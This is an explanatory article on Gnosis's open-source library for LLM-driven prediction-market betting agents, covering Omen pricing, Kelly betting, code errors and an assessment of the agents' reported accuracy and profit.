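# Gnosis's prediction-market-agent-tooling: a library for forecasting and betting agents, and their record

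## The library and the markets it bets on

prediction-market-agent-tooling is an open-source Python library for building programs that forecast the answers to questions about future events and bet on those forecasts. Gnosis, an organisation that develops blockchain software, publishes it. Most of the programs, known as agents, use large language models to research a question and arrive at a probability, and they place their bets on prediction markets. Gnosis' *Welcome to Prediction Market Agent Tooling*, the opening page of the documentation, gives the library's purpose as benchmarking, deploying and monitoring such agents. A companion repository, prediction-market-agent, holds the agents that Gnosis itself built with the library.

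### Outcome tokens and prices

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell tokens whose payout depends on the answer to a question. One of Gnosis's examples is "Will Ethereum reach $10,000 in 2024?" Such a market has a Yes token and a No token. Each of these outcome tokens pays one unit of currency if its outcome occurs and nothing otherwise.

The prices of a Yes and a No token should add up to about one, because the two together always pay exactly one unit. If Yes costs 0.30 and No costs 0.70, a trader who puts the chance at 40% expects a Yes token to return 0.40 on average, so buying it looks profitable, and the purchase pushes the Yes price up. A trader who puts the chance at 20% would rather buy No, which should return 0.80 on average, and that purchase pushes the Yes price down. The price settles when neither side expects enough profit to keep buying. It is then a rough average of the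 traders' beliefs, weighted by how much money they will risk, which is why people read the market price (the current cost of an outcome token) as the market's probability for that outcome.

A comment in the library's code, which Gnosis' *Markets Module* reproduces, calls price and probability equal "by definition". This is a convenient rule for programming, but prices can be wrong, and an agent that bets against them is useful only when they are. Traders leave small errors uncorrected when fees would exceed the profit, and in a market with three traders the price may be one person's guess.

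### Accuracy and the Brier score

Accuracy is the share of questions on which an agent favoured the correct outcome. For example, if an agent gives Yes a probability of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 on four questions, and the answers are Yes, Yes, No and No, it is wrong only on the third, so its accuracy is 75%. Accuracy ignores confidence, so forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same.

The Brier score takes confidence into account by averaging the squared gaps between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, and lower is better. Here the gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, their squares are 0.01, 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, and the mean is 0.125. Nearly three quarters of the total comes from the one question the agent got wrong. Forecasting 0.5 on every question would score 0.25. Gnosis's developers added the Brier score to the library's monitoring tools in version 0.5.0, according to the changelog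 in Safety's *Prediction-market-agent-tooling*.

Neither measure tracks profit. An agent that always buys the favourite at 0.95 and is right 90% of the time is highly accurate but loses 0.05 per token on average. To make money, it needs an edge, meaning a probability estimate better than the market price it bets against.

### Gnosis, Omen and the case for agents

Gnosis began in 2015 as a prediction market platform, according to Gnosis' *The Rise of AI Agents in Prediction Markets* (2025). Gnosis Ltd sold the first GNO tokens in 2017. In 2021 it transferred 150,000 ether and 8 million GNO to the newly formed GnosisDAO, where GNO holders vote on spending and other proposals.

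Gnosis's main technical contribution to the field is the Conditional Token Framework, an open-source protocol that turns the possible answers to a question into tokens and handles the payout. Polymarket, which is run by a separate company, and Omen both use it. Gnosis developed Omen, and a collective called DXdao later managed it. Most of Gnosis's agents have traded on Omen. It runs on Gnosis Chain, a blockchain where a transaction costs around a cent, which matters for a program that places many small bets.

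When an Omen market closes, someone has to post the answer, with a bond, to an on-chain service called Reality.eth. Nobody can settle the market until a waiting period has passed, during which other people can challenge the answer. The library has functions for this job as well as for betting. One of them reports a question as invalid if it still has no answer more than 30 days after its market closed.

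Gnosis AI, a division of Gnosis Labs, writes the library and the agents. Gnosis introduced the team in a July 2024 post titled *Meet Gnosis AI*, which explained why it was building them. The team argued that prediction markets give accurate probabilities if they have substantial liquidity (enough money on offer to make betting worthwhile) and many rational participants. It called rational participants the "crucial missing ingredient" and said AI agents could fill that role, since a market offers an agent a well-defined task and a reward for doing it well. Better forecasts would attract human users, whose money would draw more agents.

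The argument is incomplete because an extra trader improves a price only if its probability is better than the price already there. An agent with poor forecasts makes the market worse until it runs out of money. Adding agents also doesn't by itself provide liquidity. In *Omen 2.0*, a GnosisDAO forum thread about funding a new website for Omen, the proposers wrote that every market AI agents created was getting a budget for liquidity. That money sits in a pool from which a contract called an automated market maker sells outcome tokens at a price set by a formula. Whoever funds the pool, known as the liquidity provider, can lose money to better-informed traders. So some of a good agent's winnings on Omen may come from a subsidy, and would not show that it had forecast better than anyone else.

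Many of the other traders are probably programs too. In July 2025, Gnosis counted more than 361 Olas agents active each day on Gnosis Chain. Olas is a separate project whose agents create, trade in and settle markets.

### Two repositories

The tooling library contains the code that agents share, which connects to the markets, places bets, and compares an agent's forecasts with the market's in a benchmark. The other repository contains the forecasting methods. Gnosis (2024) describes that repository as a way to explore different frameworks for AI agents, with betting as the example application. A developer can build a new agent with the library alone, writing only the part that answers the question.

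Gnosis created the agents' repository on 8 January 2024. The library's first release came about a month later, according to Ecosyste.ms' *prediction-market-agent-tooling*, a package listing from May 2024 that dates the release to three months earlier. Both use the GNU Lesser General Public License (version 3 for the library). The license lets others build on the code, including in closed products, but requires anyone who distributes a modified version of the library to share the changes.

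The newest release on PyPI, the standard index of Python packages, was 0.69.31 as of March 2026. The latest code change recorded in a public listing is a push on 10 December 2025, according to Good First Issue's *gnosis/prediction-market-agent-tooling*, which also shows a small GitHub following of 49 stars and 11 forks. The last recorded push to the agents' repository was on 9 April 2025, but that listing dates from the same day, so it does not show whether work continued.

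### The platforms compared

The library started with support for Omen and Manifold and partial support for Polymarket, and later added Seer and Metaculus. These platforms differ in what a forecaster can lose and in who sets the price. The table draws on a Mintlify-hosted guide to the framework, the library's code and, for Seer, the developers' task list in Ecosyste.ms' *gnosis/prediction-market-agent-tooling issues and pull requests*.

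| Platform | Currency | How trading works | Role in the documented code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omen | Crypto, mainly xDai, on Gnosis Chain | Automated market maker | Betting |
| Manifold | Mana, which is play money | On the company's own site, off any blockchain | Betting |
| Polymarket | USDC, a dollar-pegged token, on Polygon | Order book | Betting, with the doubts below |
| Seer | Crypto | Outcome tokens trade through general crypto exchanges | Betting |
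| Metaculus | Points | No trading; forecasters submit probabilities | Forecasting only |

On an order book, traders post the prices at which they will buy or sell, and a trade happens when two offers match, so a bettor needs somebody to take the other side. An automated market maker quotes a price at any hour as long as its pool has money. This suits a small market with few visitors, but every bet moves the price against the person placing it. Manifold uses play money, so developers can test an agent there without risking a loss, but the results are weaker evidence that the agent could earn real money.

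Gnosis's README and code conflict on Polymarket support. The README in *Prediction Market Agent Tooling*, which PyPI still displayed alongside version 0.69.31, marks Polymarket as available for benchmarking but not for deployment or monitoring. The code in *Deploy Module* lists Omen, Manifold, Polymarket and Seer as the markets that a trader agent supports.

The code is more current than the README, which mentions neither Seer nor Metaculus. The README's sample agent also returns only a yes or no, while the documented classes expect a probability. The documentation probably dates from after February 2025, when the developers still listed placing bets on Seer as an open item.

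Polymarket is listed as a supported market, but its betting code appears to have been incomplete in at least one version of the library. Each run of a trader agent starts by checking that the account has enough money to operate. In the documented version, the Polymarket code appears to inherit an empty placeholder for that check. The placeholder raises an error, so the agent would stop before looking at any questions. The documentation is undated, and Gnosis may have finished the work since.

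The default filter accepts a Manifold market only if its probability is between 1 and 99, a percentage scale, but the shared market code requires probabilities that add up to one. If the Manifold connection follows the shared code, the filter rejects every Manifold market. Developers can replace the filter, but only for Omen does the code look complete from the first check to the collection of winnings.

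### Presagio and GIP-113

Presagio is a newer website for Omen that uses the same contracts. Its developers designed it partly as a place to watch agents bet. In their September 2024 funding proposal to GnosisDAO, *GIP-113*, they requested 400,000 US dollars in a dollar-pegged token, 600 GNO and control of the web name omen.eth (Venky, Leonardo and Diogo, 2024).

They wanted visitors to be able to see which bets came from agents, read the research behind a prediction and compare agents on a leaderboard. Half of the dollar sum covered finished or nearly finished work on the basic trading pages and on early agent features, such as a filter for markets that agents had created. Another $120,000 would go to the research links, the leaderboard and a redesign, and the last $80,000 to extras such as comments and limit orders.

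One forum member objected that the proposal detailed its technical deliverables but barely made a business case. Polymarket already dominated the market, and the plan gave no reason for ordinary bettors to leave it. The plan's main target was to increase transactions by at least 500%, which is easy from a base of ten a day. The member wanted much of the grant to depend on revenue and asked who would own the finished site. Another participant disliked paying for work that the team had already done without asking.

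The team replied that revenue is the wrong test for an early product. Presagio charged no fees and earned nothing. The team's immediate aim was a site where people could see how AI affects forecasting accuracy and profit, and it would reconsider charging after 12 months. It would keep the rights to the site until the first full version and discuss ownership after that.

This concedes most of the objection. The proposal had no figures to support it as a business, but it had a better case as a research instrument, and a Gnosis AI developer supplied part of that case in the thread. The developer wrote that the team had moved to Presagio when Omen's original website went down, and that it had deployed a contract to which agents would upload their predicted probabilities and reasoning. A bet shows only a side and a stake, so outsiders need the uploaded probability to calculate a Brier score.

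A different commenter asked why the plan left Omen's ageing contracts unchanged. When a question turns out to be invalid, those contracts pay every outcome equally, which is 0.50 per token in a yes-or-no market. This distorts prices at the extremes. If an event has a 2% chance whenever its question is valid, and the question has a 10% chance of being invalid, the Yes token is worth 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.07. An agent that reads 0.07 as the event's probability will wrongly conclude that the market is badly mispriced. The commenter also predicted that Seer, then in development, might do better with more modern contracts, and that somebody would add it to Gnosis's tooling. By February 2025 Gnosis's developers were adding it.

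It is not certain whether GnosisDAO approved the grant. The forum version of the proposal is still marked as a draft, but in July 2025 Gnosis described Presagio as "backed by a Gnosis DAO proposal (GIP-113)", which suggests that the vote passed. Gnosis did not give a vote count or say how much money the team received.

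## How an agent turns a forecast into a bet

A trader agent forecasts the answer to a question and then bets on it. The developer writes only the forecasting method. The library's DeployableTraderAgent class finds a market, checks the question, chooses a side and a stake, and places the trade. The Gnosis documentation containing this code has no date or release number. Some classes have different names in what appear to be newer guides, so current releases may differ in detail.

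### One run, step by step

At the start of a run, the agent checks that its wallet can pay transaction fees, then collects the winnings from earlier bets so that it can use the money for new ones. Omen does not automatically convert winning tokens into currency, so the code goes through every position the agent still holds, skips the markets without a final answer, and calls the contract to pay out the rest.

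Next, the agent fetches up to 1,000 open markets, with those closing soonest first. It works down the list until it has answered one question. Developers can change all of these settings. Markets that close soon return the agent's money quickly, but the Mintlify-hosted guide from Gnosis suggests the most liquid markets for larger bets, because each bet moves the price less, and the newest markets for catching early pricing mistakes.

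Before looking at a market, the agent checks that its balance covers the largest bet its strategy could place, plus 1%. It then decides whether the market is worth a forecast. By default, it skips any market it has bet on in the last 24 hours, but a developer can instead spread a chosen number of bets evenly over a market's life. Two more checks use GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, to judge the question, and the code runs them last because they cost money.

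Gnosis' *Tools Module*, the documentation of the library's helper functions, contains the prompts for these checks. The first check is whether the question is predictable. The question should be specific, have a clear time frame, concern a future event and not refer to its own market, and people should probably be able to look up the answer afterwards. The second check is whether the question is invalid. Questions are invalid if they are moral questions, use relative dates such as "in 6 months", or create bets that would reward violence. A bet on whether a named politician will be alive on a certain date is invalid because a bettor could profit by killing them. A bet on whether the same politician will win an election is valid, since the main uncertainty is how people vote.

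The second check matters on Omen, where an invalid question pays every outcome equally and a good forecast may earn nothing. The first prompt strictly requires the event to be in the future but doesn't include today's date, so the model can't reliably determine whether the event has already happened. If the developer has not installed LangChain, the package that connects to the model, the second check logs that it is being skipped but then treats every question as invalid, so the agent would never bet.

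If the market passes, the library calls the developer's method. The method returns a probability for each outcome and a separate confidence value between 0 and 1, or returns nothing to skip the question. The betting strategy turns this answer into a target holding, such as two dollars' worth of Yes tokens. The library compares the target with what the agent already owns to work out what to buy or sell.

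Research can take a while, and liquidity providers can withdraw their money at any time, so the agent checks again that the market is open before it trades. If the market has closed, the agent places no trade but still counts the question as answered, so a run can end without a bet. The agent then stores its forecast and a record of its trades on platforms that allow it.

### What the developer writes

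The library splits this work between three classes, each of which extends the one before:

- DeployableAgent handles start-up and logging, and can repeat a run at a fixed interval.
- DeployablePredictionAgent fetches and filters markets, asks for a forecast and stores it. By default it supports only Metaculus, where there is nothing to buy.
- DeployableTraderAgent adds the betting strategy and the trades. A developer can switch off the trades and run everything else as a rehearsal.

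Apart from import lines, a complete trader agent that bets on a coin flip can be this short:

```python
class CoinFlipAgent(DeployableTraderAgent):
    def answer_binary_market(self, market):
        return ProbabilisticAnswer(
            p_yes=Probability(random.choice([0.0, 1.0])),
            confidence=0.5,
        )
```

A serious agent has the same structure but uses web searches and a language model instead of a random choice. The coin-flip agent that comes with the library also starts with the most liquid market and turns off all the question checks. Turning off the checks removes the 24-hour rule too, so repeated runs can bet on the same market.

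The method receives an AgentMarket object, which lets one agent run on several platforms. According to Gnosis, the object holds the question, the outcomes, their current probabilities, the fees and the closing time. Each platform has its own version of the class, with code for buying, selling, converting currencies and collecting winnings. On a platform that pays winners automatically, the collecting step does nothing.

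Some differences between markets still affect the bet. The library's main Kelly function, described below, needs the number of tokens in the market's pool. If a market has no pool, the code passes in zeros and the function stakes nothing.

### How Omen prices a bet

Omen's automated market maker keeps a pool of Yes and No tokens for each yes-or-no market. If the pool has y Yes tokens and n No tokens, the price of Yes is n/(y + n), so the scarcer token costs more.

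Suppose a trader buys Yes with a stake of s after fees. The contract turns the stake into s new Yes tokens and s new No tokens and adds them all to the pool. It then hands the trader enough Yes tokens to bring the product of the two balances back to yn. If the trader receives t tokens, then (y + s − t)(n + s) = yn, which gives

t = y + s − yn/(n + s).

gabrielfior, in *Napkin math for Binary Prediction Markets*, works through a pool of 10 Yes and 10 No tokens and a stake of 10 with no fee. The stake raises both balances to 20. The product has to return to 100, so the pool keeps 5 Yes tokens and the buyer gets 15. The quoted price was 0.50, but the buyer paid 0.67 per token on average, and the next buyer faces a price of 0.80.

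A smaller bet has the same problem to a lesser degree. If an agent stakes 2 in the same 10/10 pool, with an assumed fee of 2%, 1.96 reaches the pool and buys 11.96 − 100/11.96, or about 3.60 tokens. The average price is 2/3.60, or 0.556, a price impact of 11%. The fee accounts for about two percentage points of that impact.

A trader who puts the chance of Yes at 0.60 expects those tokens to return 2.16, a gain of 0.16. At 0.55, the expected return is 1.98, a loss of 0.02, even though 0.55 is higher than the quoted price. The trader can expect a profit only if the forecast is higher than the average price they pay, including the fee.

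### Betting for accuracy and betting for profit

The library has four betting strategies, and their bets differ most when an agent thinks the more likely outcome is overpriced. For example, an agent might give Yes a probability of 0.6 when the market price of Yes is 0.8.

The default strategy, MultiCategoricalMaxAccuracyBettingStrategy, buys the outcome to which the agent assigns the highest probability, whatever its price. For example, if the agent gives Yes a 60% chance and Yes tokens cost 0.80 each, the strategy buys Yes. One unit buys 1.25 tokens, which are worth 0.75 by the agent's own forecast, so the expected loss is a quarter of the stake.

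MaxExpectedValueBettingStrategy divides the agent's probability for each outcome by its price and buys the outcome with the highest ratio. The ratio is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, for Yes and 0.4/0.2, or 2, for No, so the strategy buys No, which would double its money on average if the forecast is right. KellyBettingStrategy also buys No, but varies the stake. MaxAccuracyWithKellyScaledBetsStrategy buys Yes, like the default, and sizes the bet with the Kelly function as if the forecast were certain.

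The table assumes that the forecast of 0.6 is correct and ignores fees and price impact.

| Strategy | Buys | Stake | Expected profit per unit staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum accuracy (default) | Yes | Fixed | −0.25 |
| Maximum expected value | No | Fixed | +1.00 |
| Kelly | No | Varies with the forecast and the price | +1.00 |
| Kelly-scaled accuracy | Yes | As if Yes were certain | −0.25 |

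In 100 such bets of one unit each, the default strategy wins about 60 and gets back 75 units, a loss of 25. Buying No wins about 40 bets but gets back 200 units, a profit of 100. Ranking agents by their share of winning bets would therefore put the strategy that loses money first. If the true chance is 0.8, as the market implies, both strategies break even before fees.

The default is still useful for testing forecasts, because its share of winning bets equals the agent's accuracy. The test costs little, since each new bet adds only the smallest amount the platform allows. A developer who wants to make money would do better with another strategy, but maximum expected value uses the quoted price and ignores fees and price impact. With a belief of 0.55 in the 10/10 pool, it would buy Yes, and a stake of 2 would have an expected loss of 0.02.

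### The Kelly criterion

The Kelly criterion sizes a bet to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. The logarithm penalises large losses heavily, since a bettor who loses half their money has to double what is left to recover. Suppose a bettor with one unit of wealth believes Yes has probability p, and spends a fraction f of the wealth on Yes tokens at price q. If Yes occurs, the bettor has 1 − f + f/q. Otherwise, 1 − f remains. The bettor chooses f to maximise

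p log(1 − f + f/q) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = (p − q)/(1 − q). With a belief of 0.6 and a price of 0.5, the bettor stakes 20%. In the earlier case, the bettor's belief in No is 0.4 and the price of No is 0.2, so the stake is 0.2/0.8, or 25%.

This rule gives the fastest long-run growth only if p is the true probability. *Betting strategies*, from Gnosis, omits this condition and calls the growth mathematically guaranteed. If a bettor believes the probability is 0.6 but it is actually 0.5, repeatedly staking 20% of their wealth at a price of 0.5 shrinks that wealth by about 2% per bet.

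The simple fraction also assumes that the bet does not move the price. For a pool, the bettor should choose the stake s that maximises p log(b − s + t) + (1 − p) log(b − s), where b is the bettor's wealth and t is the number of tokens from the pool formula. With a 10/10 pool, wealth of 10, a belief of 0.6 and no fee, the simple fraction stakes 2.00, but the stake that maximises this expression is about 1.06, because the later tokens are too expensive to be worth buying.

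The library has a function for each version. Both set b to the maximum bet instead of the agent's full wallet balance. If the textbook rule called for staking a quarter of its wealth, an agent with 100 dollars and a two-dollar maximum would stake 50 cents instead of 25 dollars. This makes the agent cautious and limits the losses from errors in the functions.

The documented functions do have errors, or at least depart from the Kelly rule:

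- The simple function, which the library uses for markets with three or more outcomes, multiplies the textbook fraction by the confidence value and again by the price of the token. For the No bet at 0.2 it stakes at most 5% of the maximum, compared with the textbook 25%. If the agent's favourite is overpriced, the strategy also buys the first other outcome on the list, whatever the agent thinks of it.
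- The full function, for yes-or-no markets, multiplies the probability itself by the confidence value. An agent with a belief of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.8 therefore bets as if its belief were 0.48. At a price of 0.5 it buys No, although it thinks Yes is underpriced.
- The full function corrects only partly for price impact. In the 10/10 example it stakes about 1.43, between the simple answer and the best one. The fee affects the size of the bet but not the side, so the function can recommend a bet whose expected profit is smaller than the fee.

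Another error occurs when the agent's belief is 0.6 and the price is 0.8. The Kelly strategy always starts from the outcome the agent thinks more likely, here Yes, and for small bets at full confidence the full function returns (0.6 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8), or −1. A negative stake means selling Yes tokens worth the whole maximum, which at 0.80 is 1.25 tokens for each unit of the maximum. Buying 1.25 No tokens has the same effect and costs 0.25. But the code drops the minus sign and spends the whole maximum on No, four times the textbook amount. Price impact reduces the overspending. In a pool of 5 Yes and 20 No tokens, with a maximum of 1 and no fee, the function stakes about 0.69, while the best stake is 0.23.

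The Kelly-scaled accuracy strategy uses the same function but sets the probability to 1, so at full confidence it bets the maximum on Yes. It also multiplies by the confidence value and ignores the sign of the result, so lower confidence doesn't always mean a smaller stake. At a price of 0.8, the stake falls to zero as confidence drops to 0.8, then rises again as confidence drops further. An agent with a confidence of 0.6 can bet almost as much as one with full confidence.

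Gnosis's developers took the full function from a trading agent by Valory, a company that works on Olas. They may have fixed some of these problems since. Gnosis' *kelly betting* describes a SimpleBinaryKellyBettingStrategy with a cap on the total position, and an example in Gnosis' *agent market* uses a separate full version for Omen. The new names suggest that the developers reorganised this code, but the formulas may be unchanged.

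### Limits on a bet

A developer can set a maximum price impact for the Kelly strategy. The code searches for the stake that would produce exactly that impact and bets either that stake or the Kelly stake, whichever is smaller. In the 10/10 pool with a 2% fee, a 10% limit would reduce a Kelly stake of 2 to about 1.73.

The documented code calculates this limit for the outcome the agent favours, even when the strategy buys the other one. In the pool of 5 Yes and 20 No tokens, a 10% impact without fees allows a stake of 16.7 on Yes but only 0.64 on No. An agent that favours Yes but buys No gets the Yes limit, which is far too high for a No bet.

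Before a purchase, the library also checks for a guaranteed loss by comparing the stake with the most the tokens could pay. For example, at a price of 0.99 and a fee of 2%, one unit buys less than 0.99 tokens, so the buyer loses money even if the outcome occurs. The check doesn't stop a bet with only an expected loss, such as the default strategy's purchase of Yes at 0.80.

When the check finds a guaranteed loss, it raises an error that nothing in the documented loop catches, so the run ends before the agent reaches the next market. The default settings make this a problem, because markets about to close often have prices near 0 or 1. Since the agent has placed no bet, the 24-hour rule doesn't exclude the market, and the next run may stop there too.

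## The agents Gnosis deployed and their live betting record

The library does everything except the forecasting, so Gnosis's agents differ mainly in how they estimate probabilities. Gnosis advertises over 60 agents in its gallery, but many share one design and differ only in the language model or betting limits.

### How the agents reach an answer

The simplest agent flips a coin. Gnosis' *Simple Agents* presents it as a baseline for agents that do research, which should beat it.

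The known-outcome agent looks for markets whose answer can already be worked out, for example because the event has happened but trading is still open. It should be right almost every time, but other traders can look up the same answer, so the winning token may already cost 0.98. Searching also costs money when it finds nothing, and Ecosyste.ms' *gnosis/prediction-market-agent issues and pull requests* lists an early code change meant to make the agent cheaper to run on questions that were still undecided.

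Think Thoroughly works through scenarios related to the question before it gives a probability. Gnosis's README also lists two runnable versions whose names suggest that they combine it with Prophet, one of them with Kelly stakes.

Prophet is the largest family. Its agents use a framework called Prediction Prophet. In *Martin Köppelmann*, a podcast interview with Gnosis's co-founder, Habibian credits the framework to the developer Polywrap, in collaboration with Gnosis and Autonolas (now called Olas). A Prophet agent splits the question into search queries, five by default, and runs them through a web search service. It then extracts the text of at least five sites and combines the evidence. A separate step uses that evidence to produce the probability.

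The main version uses the 6 August 2024 release of GPT-4o for both research and prediction. Gnosis sets the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies between runs, to 0.7 for research and 0 for prediction. The searches can therefore vary widely, while the same evidence should lead to nearly the same forecast each time. The agent bets on four markets per run. It uses the Kelly strategy to set each stake, up to a limit of between 1 and 5 dollars per market that depends on its wallet balance.

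The agent also has a price-impact cap of 0.7, so the average price it pays can be up to 1.7 times the quoted price. This limit is loose and can never stop a purchase of a token quoted above 0.59, because the average price would have to exceed 1. In a pool of 5 Yes and 20 No tokens, where No costs 0.20, a five-dollar bet on No would buy tokens at an average price of 0.33 before fees, which is still within the cap.

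Gnosis lists these versions in a guide that mentions OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, so it dates from April 2025 or later:

| Language model | Limit per market | Price-impact cap | Strategy | Status in the guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $1 to $5 | 70% | Kelly | Active |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $1 to $4.77 | 63% | Kelly | Active |
| o1 | $1 to $4 | 41.8% | Kelly | Active |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $1 to $5.95 | 138% | Kelly | Active |
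| DeepSeek Chat | $1 to $5 | 70% | Kelly | Active |
| o3-mini | $0.50 to $1 | None listed | Maximum expected value | Active |
| DeepSeek R1 | $1 to $6.50 | None listed | Maximum accuracy | Suspended, out of funds |
| GPT-4o-mini | Tiny | None listed | Not listed | Testing, "not profitable yet" |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Tiny | None listed | Not listed | Testing, "not profitable yet" |

Limits such as 4.77 dollars and 41.8% look like they came from a search over past bets. If so, profits on those same bets would overstate how well the settings work on new bets.

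Other versions test one change at a time. One makes three searches instead of five to save money. Another never sells early to take a profit, to test whether waiting for the full payout earns more. A third concentrates on new markets. It returns to a market only when it finds relevant news, and trades at most four times in each.

The Microchain agents instead run a language model in a loop, where it chooses among tools such as checking its balance, buying Yes tokens or selling them. The default is GPT-4o with up to 50 steps per run, according to Gnosis' *Microchain Agents*. Some versions can rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions that describe the model's job. One of these uses Meta's Llama 3.1 and stops after ten steps because of limits on the model service, according to Gnosis' *Microchain Agent*. Another version has a goal manager that sets the agent a goal and evaluates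 its progress.

Gnosis's *Introducing the General Agent* describes two starting prompts for this design. One told the agent to trade on prediction markets, and the other told it only to learn, survive and evolve. With the second prompt, the agent still placed a bet within ten steps. The team planned to compare the prompts by profit but had not yet determined which earned more. It expected an agent with "reasonable accuracy" to make money over time, but that holds only if the agent pays low enough prices for its bets.

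### Agents that do other jobs

Some agents in the collection don't forecast. The replication agent copies questions from other platforms to Omen and puts money in the new markets' pools. An example from Gnosis copies five Polymarket questions with 10 dollars of initial funds. The forecasting agents can bet on the copied markets, so some of the money they can win comes from another Gnosis program.

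The arbitrage agent looks for pairs of related markets whose prices are inconsistent and bets on both. A language model judges how the markets are related. Gnosis' *Specialized Agents* says one of the two bets will win whatever happens, but both can lose if the model's judgement is wrong. Other agents in the same collection monitor markets for anomalies. A social media agent uses Twitter and Farcaster to post the reasoning behind one trading agent's bets.

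### The public data trail

Every purchase, sale and payout on Omen is a public transaction on Gnosis Chain. Gnosis tells developers to give each agent its own wallet, so an outsider can reconstruct an agent's trades.

Gnosis deployed a contract, OmenAgentResultMapping, to store its agents' probabilities and reasoning. The code published by Gnosis shows that the library stores predictions by default. In the funding thread started by Venky and colleagues, the Gnosis AI developer wrote that the team would use the data for more detailed statistics. Matching these records with the trades could show whether an agent's forecasts were better than the prices it paid, but not its full profit, because the bills for language models and web searches are not on the blockchain.

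Gnosis shows its agents' activity on a live dashboard on Dune, a website for charts of blockchain data. The dashboard's numbers change, and Gnosis has published few of them in a fixed form. The definition of profit has also been unsettled. Gnosis' *Issues* includes a May 2024 request for the dashboard to track the dollar value of the outcome tokens each agent held. Without that value, an agent that has just spent 5 dollars on tokens appears to have lost 5 dollars.

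### The published results

The public record of Gnosis's own agents consists of two sets of figures. In July 2024, Gnosis reported that its top-performing agents were around 65% accurate. The announcement linked to the dashboard but did not include the number of bets, the average price or the profit.

The other figures are for the GPT-4o Prophet agent. Gnosis credits it with a 60% success rate, $834.73 in profits and the top place on the leaderboard in a guide for hackathon participants. The guide is undated and doesn't include the number of bets or a source for the figures. It links to the Presagio leaderboard, which was still a planned feature in September 2024, so the figures are probably from after that.

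Newer results are hard to find. Gabriel Fior of Gnosis spoke about the team's forecasting research at EthCC, an Ethereum conference, on 3 July 2025, but the abstract of *AI agents on prediction markets* (Fior, 2025) has no performance figures. Gnosis promoted its agents in a blog post later that month, but gave only activity counts for Olas's agents and no accuracy or profit figures for its own. The record therefore covers language models from 2024 and perhaps early 2025, which are far weaker than current ones.

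### What a 60% or 65% success rate is worth

If an agent stakes the same amount on every bet and always pays the same price, its average return is its success rate divided by that price, minus one. An agent that wins 65% of its bets at a price of 0.70 gets back 0.65/0.70, or about 0.93, for each unit it stakes, so it loses about 7%. At a price of 0.55, it gains about 18%.

| Success rate | Return at a price of 0.55 | Return at a price of 0.70 |
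|---|---|---|
| 50% | −9% | −29% |
| 60% | +9% | −14% |
| 65% | +18% | −7% |

The bottom two rows are the two rates Gnosis reported, and either is compatible with a profit or a loss. The top row is the threshold from the hackathon guide, where Gnosis accepts an agent for production if it reaches 50% accuracy, a "proxy for not losing money". That proxy is valid only if the agent pays 0.50 or less on average.

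An agent's success rate also depends on which bets it chooses. The known-outcome agent should have a very high success rate because it avoids uncertain questions. A Kelly agent can buy the outcome it considers less likely if the price is low enough, so its share of winning bets can be lower than the accuracy of its predictions.

A 50% coin flip is a weak benchmark if most questions have the same answer, and questions about whether something dramatic will happen by a deadline often resolve No. If 65% of the Omen questions in Gnosis's sample resolved No, an agent that always answered No would have matched the top agents without any research. Gnosis didn't report the share of No answers in either place. Until someone calculates it for the same questions, the top agents' 65% accuracy can't show that their research helped.

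Luck is another possible explanation. For n independent bets with a success rate of p, the standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 60%, it is 4.9 percentage points over 100 bets and 1.5 points over 1,000. With the usual margin of two standard errors, a 60% result is consistent with a true rate of 50% to 70% over 100 bets and 57% to 63% over 1,000.

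The GPT-4o agent probably made hundreds of bets or more to earn its profit of 834.73 dollars, unless it used larger stakes at some point or a few long shots paid off. If it staked 5 dollars each time at an average price of 0.50, a 60% success rate would earn it 1 dollar per bet, so it would need about 830 bets to make that profit. At an average price of 0.55, it would need about 1,800. That many bets would make pure luck a less likely explanation for the 60% success rate, but always answering No might have done as well.

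Picking the top agents after the fact makes luck more of a problem. If 20 agents all had a true accuracy of 55% and each made 100 independent bets, the best of them would score about 64% on average. The effect would be smaller for Gnosis's agents because they often bet on the same questions and so share some of their luck, but selection still tends to inflate figures like the 65%. The same problem applies to the GPT-4o agent's first place on the leaderboard.

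Gnosis reports less about the agents that did badly. DeepSeek R1 ran out of money using the maximum-accuracy strategy, which buys the favourite at any price, so its failure may reflect the betting rule as much as the forecasts. Gnosis gives no loss figure for that agent or for the two it describes as not yet profitable, so the group's total profit cannot be calculated from these sources.

### Who pays for the profits

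In a small pool, a small bet can earn a better return than a large one because a large bet raises the price more. In a pool of 10 Yes and 10 No tokens, a one-dollar bet buys tokens at an average price of 0.52 dollars before fees, and a trader who is right 60% of the time earns about 15 cents on it. A five-dollar bet raises the average price to 0.60 dollars, so the same trader only breaks even. Even a trader who knew the answer could take at most 10 dollars out of that pool, however much they staked. A profit of 834.73 dollars equals all the money in about 83 such pools, although an agent can also win money that other traders have added.

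Pools of this size existed on Gnosis Chain. Olas' *Coding Clairvoyance*, which announced a contest for trading agents, promised 900 markets with 10 xDai in each, or about $9,000 in total. The contest ranked agents by absolute profit. The rules let the organisers exclude anyone who used another account to deliberately lose money to their own agent, a trick that would make the agent look skilled in the on-chain record.

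Apart from fees, traders as a group can win only what the pools lose. Gnosis has not said how much of the 834.73 dollars came from pool funders and how much came from other traders. A profit against traders with money at risk would be stronger evidence of good forecasts. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which proposes a different test, notes that even then profit depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as accuracy.

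Model costs could consume much of the gain. Gnosis put the General Agent's language model costs at roughly 25 cents per run, but left them out of the discussion. A Prophet forecast may cost more or less. At a 9% return, a five-dollar bet earns 45 cents on average, which would cover a 25-cent forecast, but a one-dollar bet earns only 9 cents. Gnosis doesn't state whether the 834.73 dollars is before or after such costs.

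### Olas's agents on Omen and Polymarket

Olas has a longer and better-documented record on the same market. Its results show what automated traders have achieved on Omen's questions, but they don't test Gnosis's library, because Olas's agents use its own software.

The Omen agent has been running since 2023. Olas' *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (2026) gave it its current name, Omenstrat. It pays other agents, known as Mechs, for forecasts and then decides whether to bet. By January 2026 it used GPT-4.1, ranked the available forecasting tools and filtered out unsuitable markets.

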